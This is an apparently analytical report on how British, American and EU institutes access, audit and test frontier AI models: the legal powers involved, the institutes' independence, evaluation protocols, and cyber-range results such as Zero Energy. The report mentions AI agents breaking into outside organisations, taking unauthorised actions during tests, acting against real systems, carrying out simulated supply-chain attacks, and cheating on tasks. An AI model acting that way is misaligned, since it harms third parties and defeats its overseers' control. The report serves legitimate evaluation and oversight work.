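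Under Article 91 the Office can demand documents and information. The European Commission's *Article 92*, in its online edition of the Act, lets the Office evaluate the model itself if that information is not enough to judge whether a company has complied, or if the Office wants to investigate risks on a European scale, particularly after an alert from its scientific panel. The Office must first consult a board of member states' representatives. It can then carry out the evaluation itself or appoint independent experts.

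The Commission can request access through an interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". This wording is probably broad enough to include weights and reasoning text, but it mentions neither, so a company could dispute a demand for them. The Commission must state the legal basis, purpose and deadline of each request, and the fine for refusing. Fines under Article 101 can reach €15 million or 3% of the company's annual worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026).

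The Office began using its information powers quickly. It sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know, among other things, how much access developers give to outside evaluators (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). If a company ignores a request, the Commission can issue a second one and then impose a fine.

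In October Virkkunen confirmed that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests, after agents from both companies broke into outside organisations during the summer. The Office had found that the documents the companies volunteered were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. Legal experts disagree about whether the Act applies to these incidents. The answer could also affect audits, because the Act mainly regulates models already on the EU market, and an institute would prefer to test them earlier. *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report on 5 December that the Office might open its first formal cases that month or in January.

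There is no public sign that the Office has used Article 92 to test a model, and it may not yet be ready to. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a study in which the think tank Pour Demain judged the Office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for general-purpose models alone by 2030. The Office has appointed a scientific adviser to support model testing. In the European Commission's *Call for participants*, it also asked experts for advice on "embedded evaluations", which suggests testers working inside the companies. That would be much better access than the British and American institutes have obtained by asking, though they have tested many models without legal powers.

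### Claude Mythos Preview

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, it shared the model with about 150 organisations involved in cyber defence. UK AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive it for safety testing. The EU's AI Office would not have enforcement powers for almost four months, and the other members of the Network had no way to require access. UK AISI published its findings six days after the announcement, but no government institute outside Britain and the United States could repeat the tests.

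The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that the model solved 73% of the institute's expert-level hacking exercises. No model could solve any of these before April 2025. It was also the first model to complete "The Last Ones", the institute's 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. It failed to complete a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which involves industrial control systems.

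These results are impressive for a report that came out so soon, but they also show how limited time restricts what an institute can find. Each attempt at a simulation could use up to 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. The model was still making progress at that limit, and the institute expected it to do better with more. The scores are therefore closer to a minimum than to a full measure of the model's abilities. A longer window would have allowed more tokens per attempt and more attempts. The institute did not report when it received the model, so the six days do not show how long the testing lasted.

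A month later the institute tested a newer version of Mythos Preview. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that it solved The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, luck may account for part of the difference between versions. Still, the first version's failure to complete Cooling Tower, reported in April, was no longer reassuring. The institute had already advised against taking comfort from that failure. The first version had got stuck in the ordinary office network, so its failure revealed little about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

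The institute could correct the record because it still had access. An auditor with a single short window could not have done so, and also has to choose between testing early and testing late. A version that arrives months before launch leaves time for thorough work, but the developer may improve it afterwards. One that arrives in the last week is close to the final product but leaves little time to test it. Brundage and colleagues found that outside evaluators rarely get a model more than a few weeks before launch and often have only days to assess it. A sensible compromise would be to test an early version fully and repeat the most important tasks on the final one, but the developer has to agree to provide both.

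Auditors who lack information about a model's training have more difficulty explaining why its score has risen. A new version might score higher because it is a more capable attacker, or because it was trained on something similar to the test. The institute had described its simulation The Last Ones in a published paper, and developers often decline to promise that they will not train on material from outside tests. Nothing suggests that Anthropic trained Mythos on the institute's simulations, but an auditor without the training records cannot rule it out.

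### Models anyone can test

Open-weight models avoid most of these difficulties, because an institute can run them on its own machines for as long as it likes. CAISI did not need an agreement with DeepSeek to evaluate its models. An auditor can apply every white-box method, including fine-tuning to remove safeguards, and can read the full reasoning text. The weights do not change during the test, so laboratories in London, Tokyo and Nairobi can be sure they are examining the same model. With a closed model, two institutes that get different scores must first find out whether the developer gave them the same version.

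However, the institute usually has to wait for the release like everyone else. Many developers that publish weights keep their training data private. The strongest models are still closed, so an institute that tested only open ones would be studying abilities that closed models had reached several months earlier. Testing open models can still help with closed ones. Casper and colleagues note that researchers developed several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 using an open model, then found that they worked on the closed ones too.

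## Independence from developers and from governments

Taxpayers fund both UK AISI and CAISSI, so neither depends on fees from the companies whose models it tests. That gives them an advantage over auditors hired by developers, but money is only one way to influence an audit. A company or government can also choose the auditors, steer them away from certain subjects, withhold the model, hold back the report, or ignore it. An institute may be well protected against some of these but not others.

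### Six parts of independence

| Question | UK AISI | CAISSI |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays? | The British government | Congress, plus a federal loan |
| Who hires? | Its ministry | The Commerce Department, with intervention from the White House |
| Who chooses the tests? | The institute, within ministers' priorities | The centre, within the administration's priorities |
| Who controls access to closed models? | Developers; the White House has also intervened | Developers |
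| Who can edit or delay a report? | The government, since the institute is part of a ministry | The government; officials halted publication in June 2026 |
| Who acts on the findings? | Developers, if they choose; British security agencies | Developers, if they choose; federal agencies |

Funding is the easiest of these to check. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts the American centre's 2026 funds at about $15 million, counting both money from Congress and a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund that is spread over two years. Legislators could punish an institute for an unwelcome finding by cutting its budget, but they would normally have to do it in public.

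Hiring leaves more room for quiet influence. According to Transformer, the White House removed Collin Burns as head of the American centre, partly because it disliked Anthropic, his former employer. Such hostility is as much a bias as loyalty to the company would be. A government has good reason to keep a company's recent employee away from audits of that company, but the White House could have excluded Burns from work on Anthropic's models and kept him as director.

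Ministers in both countries also set priorities for testing, which is normal for a public body. The British government ruled out a focus on bias, so if a reader finds no recent British report on biased outputs, the testers may not have looked for them.

Control over the report is harder to judge from outside. The New York Times found that UK AISI keeps much of its research private and shares it only with certain agencies and companies. Some of this secrecy is necessary, because publishing some findings, such as working instructions for making anthrax, would be dangerous. But outsiders can't tell whether a result was withheld because it was dangerous or because it was embarrassing.

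### Ties to the developers

Many people who know how to test frontier models learned to do it at the companies that build them. Paul Christiano, the American centre's head of AI safety, used to lead work at OpenAI on model alignment (getting models to do what people intend). People with this experience know where to look for weaknesses, so an institute that refused to hire them would probably run worse tests.

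The risk to independence is greater when staff leave. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told a House hearing that CAISI should recruit talented people for "tours of duty", according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* (2026). Some British staff also describe their jobs as tours of duty. Developers are among the most likely employers for staff who finish a tour, so a tester who hopes to join one has a reason not to embarrass it. An institute could require a waiting period before staff join a company they have tested, but this would make recruitment even harder. It could also publish how many leavers go to each developer, at almost no cost.

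Shareholdings are simpler to deal with. Ian Hogarth, the chair of UK AISI, was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after he joined the institute. The company was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023 and nearly $900 billion by May 2026. A £10,000 stake would have grown to about £2.25 million over that period, before dilution from new shares. Hogarth called the decision to sell "expensive". The sale ended his financial interest in Anthropic's success, but any favourable opinion of the company that led him to invest may remain.

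The institutes also do research with the companies they test. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* describes the 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic as covering both access to models and joint research on evaluation. A developer can often spot a faulty test of its own model faster than anyone else. But a company that helps design a test also learns what it covers, and may train its next model on similar material without intending to cheat. The institute can reduce this risk by choosing the final tasks alone and keeping them secret.

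Dependence on voluntary access is probably the most serious of these ties, because an auditor that needs the next model has a reason to go easy on the current one. Developers can withhold this access, as UK AISI found in September 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* relays a Financial Times report that Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on 1 September without first giving it to the institute, although comparable American organisations did get it. It was reportedly the first major model that a developer had kept from the institute before launch.

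A month earlier, the institute's testers had caught OpenAI and Anthropic agents taking unauthorised actions in the lab. British officials suspected that Anthropic was falling into line with the Trump administration, and later news fits that explanation better than retaliation, which the timing might suggest. Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) relayed a report on 25 September that the White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before sharing them with partners. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reported that the administration wanted its own review to come first. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) summarised a Telegraph report of 11 October that the administration had then withdrawn the request. Anthropic did not explain its decision,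 so the connection is unproven. Either way, UK AISI needs the tolerance of a foreign government as well as the goodwill of companies.

The British government responded mildly. A Cabinet Office spokesperson said that the institute still worked closely with its industry partners, "including Anthropic", and had just tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release. This was a fair point, since one missing model does not show a policy. But a government with the power to demand the model might have been blunter. Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI and creators' rights, concluded that an institute relying on developers to volunteer "has no teeth" and called for mandatory testing.

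None of this shows that the institute has softened a finding. It has reported major safety gaps in every leading model it tested, which suggests it is willing to criticize developers. But softening would be hard to detect, because testers could disclose an awkward result only in the private report to the company.

Defenders of close cooperation argue that it gets flaws fixed, and they have some evidence. NIST points to posts in which OpenAI and Anthropic described specific security improvements they had made after tests by CAISI and UK AISI. Transformer found that the documents accompanying OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models list several vulnerabilities discovered by UK AISI and none discovered by CAISI. These admissions are believable because companies have little reason to invent flaws in their own products, but they cover only the flaws that the companies chose to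 mention. A count from UK AISI of the serious flaws it had reported for each model, and of how many remained at launch, would be more informative.

Cooperation with the developer seems worth the risk in safeguard testing, where the developer can confirm a weakness and fix it within days. It is less reassuring when an institute is assessing whether a model is too dangerous to release, because the company has far more to lose and may have no quick fix.

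### The halt to American publication

On 9 June 2026, a week after President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, Amrith Ramkumar of The Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarises the report, the officials included Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, and intended a pause while the government put the executive order into effect. CAISI would continue testing models and working with other agencies.

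The officials acted amid concern that models such as Mythos could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. This concern is a good reason to remove dangerous details from a report, but a weak reason to withhold every report. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* describes the result as censorship of a civilian body with a public mission. Rivalry between agencies may also have contributed. People familiar with the matter told the Journal that some officials believed the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

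Despite the halt, on 23 July NIST published UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test of a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. One exception does not establish a pattern, and the British institute's involvement may have made this report easier to release. But if the US government published assessments of Chinese models and withheld those of American ones, it could mislead the public even if every published number were correct.

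Members of both parties in Congress objected. Budd (2026), a Republican senator, wrote to Cairncross and Kratsios on 26 June asking them to let the centre publish its research "to the extent possible". In August Khanna asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to justify the halt by 1 September. He also asked why the centre had removed documentation about its testing agreements with companies. In May the Commerce Department had deleted, without explanation, a section of its website on the agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. In November, three months after the agencies finished the framework for carrying out the order, ABC News still described the centre as having stopped publishing.

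By then the White House was also becoming more involved in the centre's daily work. Reuters reported in October that the three senior officials due to move there would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official said coordination problems with the Commerce Department had made the move necessary. According to the same report, Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the centre about six months earlier. If that is right, Cairncross was already helping to run CAISI when he helped to silence it.

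Two former government officials told the Associated Press, in a report ABC News carried on 8 November, that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that the White House might alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. The informality makes this harder to rule out, because a formal arrangement would at least specify who may read a draft and who may change it.

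### What closeness to government can bring

Some people, however, told the Associated Press that closer ties to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Kratsios, one of the officials who would supervise the transferred staff, had told Congress in July that the centre "can certainly benefit from more resources", but by November its annual allocation had not risen.

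The centre's distance from power had limited its usefulness. In June 2026 the administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The centre seems to have tested one of them only days earlier, and its director reportedly received a technical briefing, but Transformer concludes that the evaluations had little influence on the decision. White House advisers, cabinet members and business leaders fought over the decision instead.

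UK AISI has had much closer ties to its government. Jade Leung advised the prime minister on AI while she was the institute's chief technology officer, and an interim director came from GCHQ. Transformer credits the institute with more influence across government, including through its work with the National Cyber Security Centre. Leung's two roles carried a risk because someone who helps make a policy may be reluctant to publish evidence against it. Still, the institute continued to publish unflattering results about important companies.

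Security agencies can also supply knowledge that a civilian institute lacks. Budd, who wanted the centre to keep publishing, also wanted it to work with the NSA because of the agency's expertise in cybersecurity. An agency that tracks real attackers can tell testers which skills would matter most in an attack and may know of attack methods that no public benchmark includes.

The British and American institutes differ more in whether they can still publish than in how close they are to political power. An institute could receive advice and secret information from the White House and remain credible if officials could delete only details that would help an attacker, had to mark each deletion, and could not delay a report beyond a fixed date. CAISI has no publicly stated protections of this kind.

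### Judging a rival's models

On 30 September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models and reported "shortcomings and risks" in the title. The American government was judging a foreign competitor. In July the administration had already directed CAISI, in its *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), to examine Chinese models for "alignment with Chinese Communist Party talking points and censorship" and to publish the results as appropriate.

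Looking for Chinese propaganda in Chinese models is legitimate, but the instruction specifies in advance which country's models to examine and what fault to look for. The same plan told NIST to delete references to misinformation from its general guide to AI risks. It also said that federal agencies should buy only models free of "top-down ideological bias", which set a political standard of sorts for American developers. A fairer test would ask models from both countries the same questions and include subjects that are sensitive in Washington as well as in Beijing.

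CAISI's evaluations of Chinese models have defenders in both parties. Budd praised the centre for exposing significant security vulnerabilities in DeepSeek's models so that businesses could avoid unsafe Chinese products. Khanna complained that it had reportedly stopped publishing results on propaganda in its latest evaluations of Chinese models, and asked whether it would test for propaganda in future. Both men value the evaluations as a defence against a rival, which is a reason to conduct them but doesn't show that they are accurate.

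Repeating the tests gives better evidence, and sceptical laboratories anywhere can do this with DeepSeek's models because the company publishes the weights. British results are also consistent with the American ones. CAISI found in November 2025 that Kimi K2 Thinking, then the most capable Chinese model, lagged behind the leading American models, and UK AISI later found that DeepSeek V4-Pro was several months behind the best closed models in hacking. But Britain is an American ally and depends on American companies for access to models, so agreement from a less involved country would be stronger evidence.

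An institute with an interest in the outcome can make its work easier to check by using a public benchmark, as the testers did in the joint assessment of Kimi K3. They used Carnegie Mellon University's ExploitBench, which has 41 tasks, each based on a real flaw in the software that runs code in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious outcome, in which an attacker can run any code on the target, while the strongest models did so in 20 tasks on average. In the British institute's 32-step simulated attack, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models.

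UK AISI and CAISI also reported results that were less welcome to the US government. Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, against 24% for GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model in June. It completed the whole simulated attack once in ten attempts, so the testers concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company networks. They warned that their overall estimate of its hacking ability was more uncertain than those for other models because it rested on a single benchmark.

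The testers switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, then reported that Kimi K3's safeguards had not stopped it from attempting attacks. Both choices make sense for a capability test. But the testers did not check whether the public American versions, with their safeguards on, would attempt the same attacks, so the assessment cannot show how much safer those versions are. A reader who already distrusts Chinese models could easily miss this limitation.

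### Setting the threshold and applying it

Executive Order 14409 creates a conflict inside government because it gives the NSA a part in designing the secret tests and lets the agency's director decide which models count as "covered frontier models" (Federal Register). Mingyan (Iris) Liu criticises this arrangement in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), arguing that nobody outside the process has both the expertise and the position to catch a mistake.

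The NSA could wrongly designate a harmless model, delaying the developer and wasting the government's effort, or wrongly clear a dangerous one, which could then reach the public without the safeguards it needed. Liu also expects the secrecy to discourage companies from taking part, since they can't examine the tests or check that the agency treats competitors alike. Because the scheme is voluntary, the government could then be unable to test the models it worries about most.

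Other critics think authority is too scattered. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, called the arrangement a "three-headed hydra" because the order makes the Treasury, the NSA and the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA jointly responsible for the tests. The two complaints are compatible, because three bodies develop the tests but one official makes the final determination. The other two bodies may do little to check that official. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, points out that the administration has cut CISA's staff by a third and forced out nearly all its senior career officials.

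Liu proposes giving the technical work to federally funded research centres, which universities or nonprofits usually run for the government. She names four, including MIT Lincoln Laboratory and a centre at MITRE. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they would not depend on money from AI developers. Under her plan, as the Federation of American Scientists describes it, the developer would give the model to one of these centres, which would test it in an isolated environment and keep full logs. The centre would then send the government a classified report stating whether the model exceeded each threshold, fell short of it, or could not be judged with confidence, but the decision would remain with the NSA director.

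The plan borrows from FedRAMP, the programme through which federal agencies approve cloud services. Under FedRAMP, independent assessors examine each service, but an agency official decides whether to accept the risk. As a starting point for a proper estimate, Liu suggests budgeting $30–75 million for the first year and $20–50 million a year after that. The first year would cost at least three times CAISSI's annual allocation, so Congress might reasonably ask whether to strengthen the existing centre instead.

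Outside assessors would make results harder to manipulate, and allowing an undetermined verdict is better than forcing a yes or no on every model. But the Defense Department sponsors all four centres and the NSA is part of that department, so the assessors would be more independent of developers than of the agency whose decisions they were supposed to check. They would also apply a threshold set by the government, and could not correct it if it were wrong.

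The public has little chance of checking the process. In September organisations from the left and the right asked the administration to release its testing framework, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026). The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for documents and reached an agreement with the government that month, but The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that Cairncross's office later declined to release the key ones. Under Liu's plan the assessors' reports would be classified too, and the NSA director could overrule the assessors without the public knowing. Requiring the director to give the congressional intelligence committees written reasons for doing so would provide some check without revealing the tests.

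## How a test is designed and run

Once an institute has obtained a model, it has to turn a broad worry, such as whether the model could help someone make a weapon, into tasks, a score and a finding. NIST and the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science have both published guidance on how to do this. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments until 31 March 2026 on a draft guide, NIST AI 800-2. NIST does not seem to have issued a final version. The Network's *Best Practice*, from July 2026, builds on NIST AI 800-2 and still cites it as a draft.

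Both documents cover automated evaluations, in which software scores the model's answers, often with a second language model as the judge. The Network wrote mainly for outside evaluators, including beginners, who use tests that already exist. UK AISI's hardest tests are far more elaborate but follow much the same steps.

Suppose a health ministry wants to know whether a new model could coach an untrained person through difficult laboratory work. To find out, the institute decides to ask the model 200 questions about failed experiments.

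| Step | What goes in | What comes out | What commonly goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| State the decision | The ministry's question | A written purpose | Testers choose the purpose after seeing the scores |
| Define the capability | The purpose | A precise definition and a list of exclusions | One score mixes several skills |
| Choose or build tasks | The definition and a survey of existing tests | 200 questions with known weaknesses | Questions are too easy, or the model saw them in training |
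| Fix the protocol | The questions and the budget | Rules for prompts, settings and scoring | The prompt suits one model better than another |
| Run elicitation experiments | A separate share of the questions | Final settings and a record of rejected ones | Testers tune on the questions that produce the final score |
| Write the code | The protocol | A numbered version of the test | Someone changes the test without a record |
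| Run and log | The code and the model | Scores and full logs | The full run starts before a small trial |
| Debug | Early logs | Corrections and reruns | A faulty copy of the model looks like a weak model |
| Read transcripts | Full logs | Failures sorted by cause | Refusals count as inability |
| Report | All of the above | A finding with its limits | The claim is broader than the questions |

### From a question to a set of tasks

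The institute should write down the test's purpose first, because later choices depend on it. If the ministry only wants to know whether the new model is better than the last one, the institute can give both models the same questions and compare the scores. If the ministry has to decide whether to warn laboratories and suppliers, the institute also needs to know how human experts score on the questions, since a score of 60% could be far above or far below theirs. Enough experts must answer the questions for their average to be reliable.

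Evaluators next define the ability they will test. The Network recommends defining it precisely in advance and listing what the definition leaves out. For example, "skill in biology" is too vague to test, but "the ability to work out why a described experiment failed" is specific enough and makes clear that the test won't cover obtaining materials or handling equipment. If the definition includes several skills, each needs its own score. Otherwise, a model that reads images badly could appear to lack biology knowledge because half the questions included photographs.

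Most evaluators then look for an existing benchmark. The Network asks them to read some of the questions themselves and to check that the benchmark is not "saturated", meaning that the strongest models all score too highly for it to distinguish between them. They should also be wary of choosing a test because a machine can score it easily. An institute that chooses multiple-choice questions for this reason could end up measuring recall when the ministry had asked about coaching.

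A benchmark's difficulty labels may not predict how often a model solves the tasks. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking skills, gives results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on tasks that involve real software and hardware. Sol solved 14% of the "easy" tasks, 15% of the "medium" ones and 17% of the "hard" ones. Its successor, GPT-6 Astra, solved 63%, 30% and 39% respectively. Chance may explain some of this if the sets were small, but the labels were a poor predictor of Sol's results.

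The test questions may also have been in a model's training data. Keeping questions or answers private reduces this risk, and NIST has started a programme that tests models on data they could not have been trained on. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*, the programme will begin with models that process images as well as text.

The Network's guidance does not cover how to build a new test, although the large institutes build many of their own. An institute that writes its own questions can keep them secret and tailor them to the ministry's concern. But nobody else will have reported scores on them, so the institute loses an easy way to spot problems.

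### Same conditions or best conditions

The protocol is the complete set of rules for the test, from the wording of the prompts to the scoring. Some settings that look minor have large effects. Many models can spend more or less effort on reasoning before they answer, and more effort generally raises the score. Allowing more attempts can also raise it. If a model has a 30% chance of solving a problem, and testers count the problem as solved when any of five independent attempts succeeds, the chance rises to about 83%. Counting this way makes sense if the concern is a persistent criminal, who needs only one good answer, but it would overstate the reliability of a model that a hospital needs to be right every time. *NIST benchmark reliability*, a Princeton response to the NIST draft, calls accuracy "necessary but insufficient" and urges NIST to make reliability an objective in its own right.

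The hardest choice in the protocol is whether to test every model under identical conditions or under the conditions that suit each one best. The Network addresses this by separating how answers are produced from how they are scored. Every model should always be scored by the same judge using the same criteria, but how far to standardise the prompts and settings depends on the purpose of the test.

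Suppose the institute gives two models the same prompt and they score 70% and 55%. It then spends a week finding the best prompt for each, and they score 72% and 71%. If the ministry plans to install one of the models with standard instructions, the 15-point gap is the relevant result. If it wants to know which model would be more dangerous in skilled hands, the second pair of scores is relevant, and the models are almost equal. Publishing only the first pair would make the second model seem much safer than it is.

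Tuning can also favour companies whose models the testers already know well. An institute could limit this by spending the same number of hours on each model and publishing the scores from before and after tuning. The Network similarly asks for a record of every setting the testers tried and why they kept or dropped it.

Elicitation can also make a model look better than it is. If testers try thirty prompts on the same 200 questions and keep the best, part of the improvement will come from that prompt happening to suit those questions. The Network therefore recommends dividing the questions into three sets, an approach it takes from UK AISI, which published a protocol for elicitation experiments in July 2025. In the invented audit, testers might experiment freely with 5 questions, tune the prompts and settings on 145, and save the last 50 for the final score. The Network describes failing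 to keep the tuning and final questions apart as one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation.

This protection shrinks the final set, which makes the score coarser. With only 50 final questions, each is worth two percentage points. If the institute had 40 practice break-ins instead of 200 questions, the recommended final share of 20–30% would leave only 8 to 12. The Network calls its percentages a rule of thumb and notes that a very large collection needs a smaller tuning share. Small collections are the problem, and they can be hard to enlarge because a single simulated network can take months to build. Testers who have only one would have to tune on a different network and hope that the settings carried over.

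### Running the test and reading the transcripts

Once the testers have settled the protocol, they write the code that carries it out and number each version, so they can tell whether two scores came from the same test. If one model scores 60% in March and another scores 66% in June, but somebody replaced ten ambiguous questions in between, the June model may be no better.

The testers then run a small trial and check that the logs are complete before paying for the full run. The Network wants evaluators to keep everything the model received and produced, the judge's logs, and a record of the exact model version, provider, code and settings. Without that record, another laboratory could not repeat the test, and the original testers might struggle to do so.

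An early comparison with the developer's published scores can reveal a faulty copy of the model. Companies that host models sometimes store the weights with less numerical precision to save money, or limit how much text a model can process at once, and an institute that runs an open-weight model on its own machines can misconfigure it. Two laboratories can therefore start from the same weights and still test systems with noticeably different abilities, which limits the advantage of open-weight models for repeating tests. A large gap in scores may also mean that the developer elicited better performance, so testers have to investigate it before they conclude that the copy is faulty.

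Testers read the transcripts to find out why a model got its score. Suppose the model gets 30 of the final 50 questions right, or 60%. The testers read the other 20 transcripts and find six refusals and two correct answers that the scoring program missed because of their format. Counting the two correct answers raises the score to 64%. The refusals are harder to correct for because the model might have answered all six questions correctly or none, so its score without refusals could be anywhere from 64% to 76%. The institute can report that range or ask the developer for a version with fewer safeguards.

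Testers should not reword the prompt until the refusals stop and then report the new score on the same 50 final questions, because that would turn the final set into a tuning set. It is safer to read transcripts carefully during tuning, when the testers can still change things. They also need to read transcripts of some successful attempts, since models sometimes reach the right answer by cheating.

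A large evaluation produces far more text than people can read, so testers can search for typical refusal phrases or have another language model flag suspicious transcripts. The Network asks testers to check the flags against human judgement on a representative sample, and to do the same when a language model scores answers.

The Network admits it does not know which of these practices an evaluator with little money should prioritize. Keeping a separate final set and reading a sample of failures are probably among the last practices to cut, because they cost little and catch errors that more computing would only repeat.

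The report should give the score with its margin of error, the settings, whether the safeguards were on, and any sign that the model recognised the test. The Network's guidance does not cover how to interpret a result. This is a serious gap, because an audit has to end in a judgement. The ministry cannot tell from a score between 64% and 76% on written questions whether an untrained person could do the laboratory work with the model's help.

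### The shared tools

UK AISI has released much of the software for these steps. Inspect, which it published in April 2024, sends prompts to a model, lets the model use tools, grades the answers and records the results. The institute added a collection of ready-made tests, Inspect Evals, in November 2024. In August 2025 it released a toolkit for sandboxes, the isolated computer environments where agents can run commands without reaching other systems. Singapore's Moonshot does some of the same work as Inspect and includes public benchmarks.

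Two later tools help people analyse what a model did. Inspect Scout is used to analyse transcripts, and the institute published a step-by-step procedure for it in early 2026. Transect, from October 2026, helps an evaluator follow an agent's work, find the parts that need a closer look, and check an interpretation against the transcript. An agent's run can last many hours, so an evaluator who reads only a summary may easily accept a wrong explanation of how the agent succeeded.

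These tools standardise the mechanics of a test. If two institutes both use Inspect, they can exchange code and read each other's logs without worrying that the other's in-house software lost some of the answers. They can still choose different questions, spend different amounts of effort on prompts, and disagree about what counts as a success, although Inspect can record those choices.

### Tests outside the guide

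*Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026), from the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, lists what the Network's guidance leaves out, including tests of agents, red-teaming, propensity tests and studies of human users. Leaving these out is understandable in a first guide for beginners, but they make up much of the institutes' work and include most of the tests behind their alarming findings. UK AISI has had to develop its own methods for each.

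UK AISI's most elaborate agent tests are *cyber ranges*, simulated networks such as The Last Ones. Experts build the machines and place weaknesses in them, usually arranged so that each one leads to the next. UK AISI acknowledged in 2026 that its ranges had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

Agents can affect the outside world during a test, a danger that question-and-answer tests don't carry. The AI Security Institute used to give agents internet access in some cyber tests because a real attacker would have it. In a small number of runs, agents acted against real people and systems, and the institute paused its riskiest cyber tests. According to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it reconsidered how it designs the tests and resumed most testing around the start of October with tighter internet controls and live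 monitoring. The restrictions seem clearly worthwhile, but an agent without internet access can't look up a recently published software flaw, so its score may understate what an attacker could do with the agent.

Red-teaming, by contrast, tests whether a determined person could get dangerous help from a model despite its safeguards. Good average performance matters little here, because one reliable way past the safeguards can be enough. In February 2026 UK AISI reported that it could automatically produce attacks that worked against the best-defended systems. It also studies safeguards built into models during training. In October it found that removing dangerous material from the training data of open-weight protein models was effective, but that further training might undo the protection.

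Propensity tests measure whether a model would commit a harmful act unprompted. Testers usually push a model hard during elicitation, but here that would show only that it can commit the act. In September 2026 the institute found that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people rely on, more often than earlier OpenAI models had. The comparison between models is probably more reliable than the rate itself, because the rate depends on how much temptation the testers put into the simulation.

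Studies of human users come closest to answering the ministry's question. The institute could give one group of untrained people the model and another only internet search, then compare how they do. UK AISI has run large experiments on how chatbots persuade people, published in *Science* in December 2025, and a pilot study of whether AI makes workers more productive. Such studies need recruits, supervision and time, so an institute is unlikely to complete one in the few weeks it has with a model before release. It often has to estimate from faster tests how much the model would help a person.

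### Zero Energy

In December 2026 UK AISI published results from Zero Energy, its hardest cyber range so far. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), by the institute's Cyber and Autonomous Systems team, states that the aim was to find out whether a model could discover and use a way into a company network when the testers had not planted one. The institute needed a harder test because Claude Mythos Preview had already completed The Last Ones, which has a planted route and weak defences.

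Zero Energy imitates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. UK AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it with SpecterOps, an American security firm. They divided it into corporate, management and research systems and added protections such as encrypted internal traffic and software that detects attacks on individual machines. Experts worked through the ways an attacker might get in and reviewed the design to close unintended routes. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cyber agency, helped review the security architecture.

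Leaving out the planted route makes a test more realistic but failure harder to interpret. When a model fails on a range with a known route, the testers know it missed something. If every model had failed on Zero Energy, the institute would not have known whether the models were weak or the network had no way in.

Each model started on a machine with access to the network but no login details for the company's systems. The testers told it to gain administrative control of the research systems by recovering a particular administrator's password hash, a scrambled form of the password. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the models received only this objective.

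| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | — | — |

An unrelated infrastructure fault cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. Excluding it is reasonable, and counting it as a failure would barely change the results. The fastest run, by GPT-6.2 Astra, took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The median is a better guide to what an attacker could expect than that figure, which made headlines.

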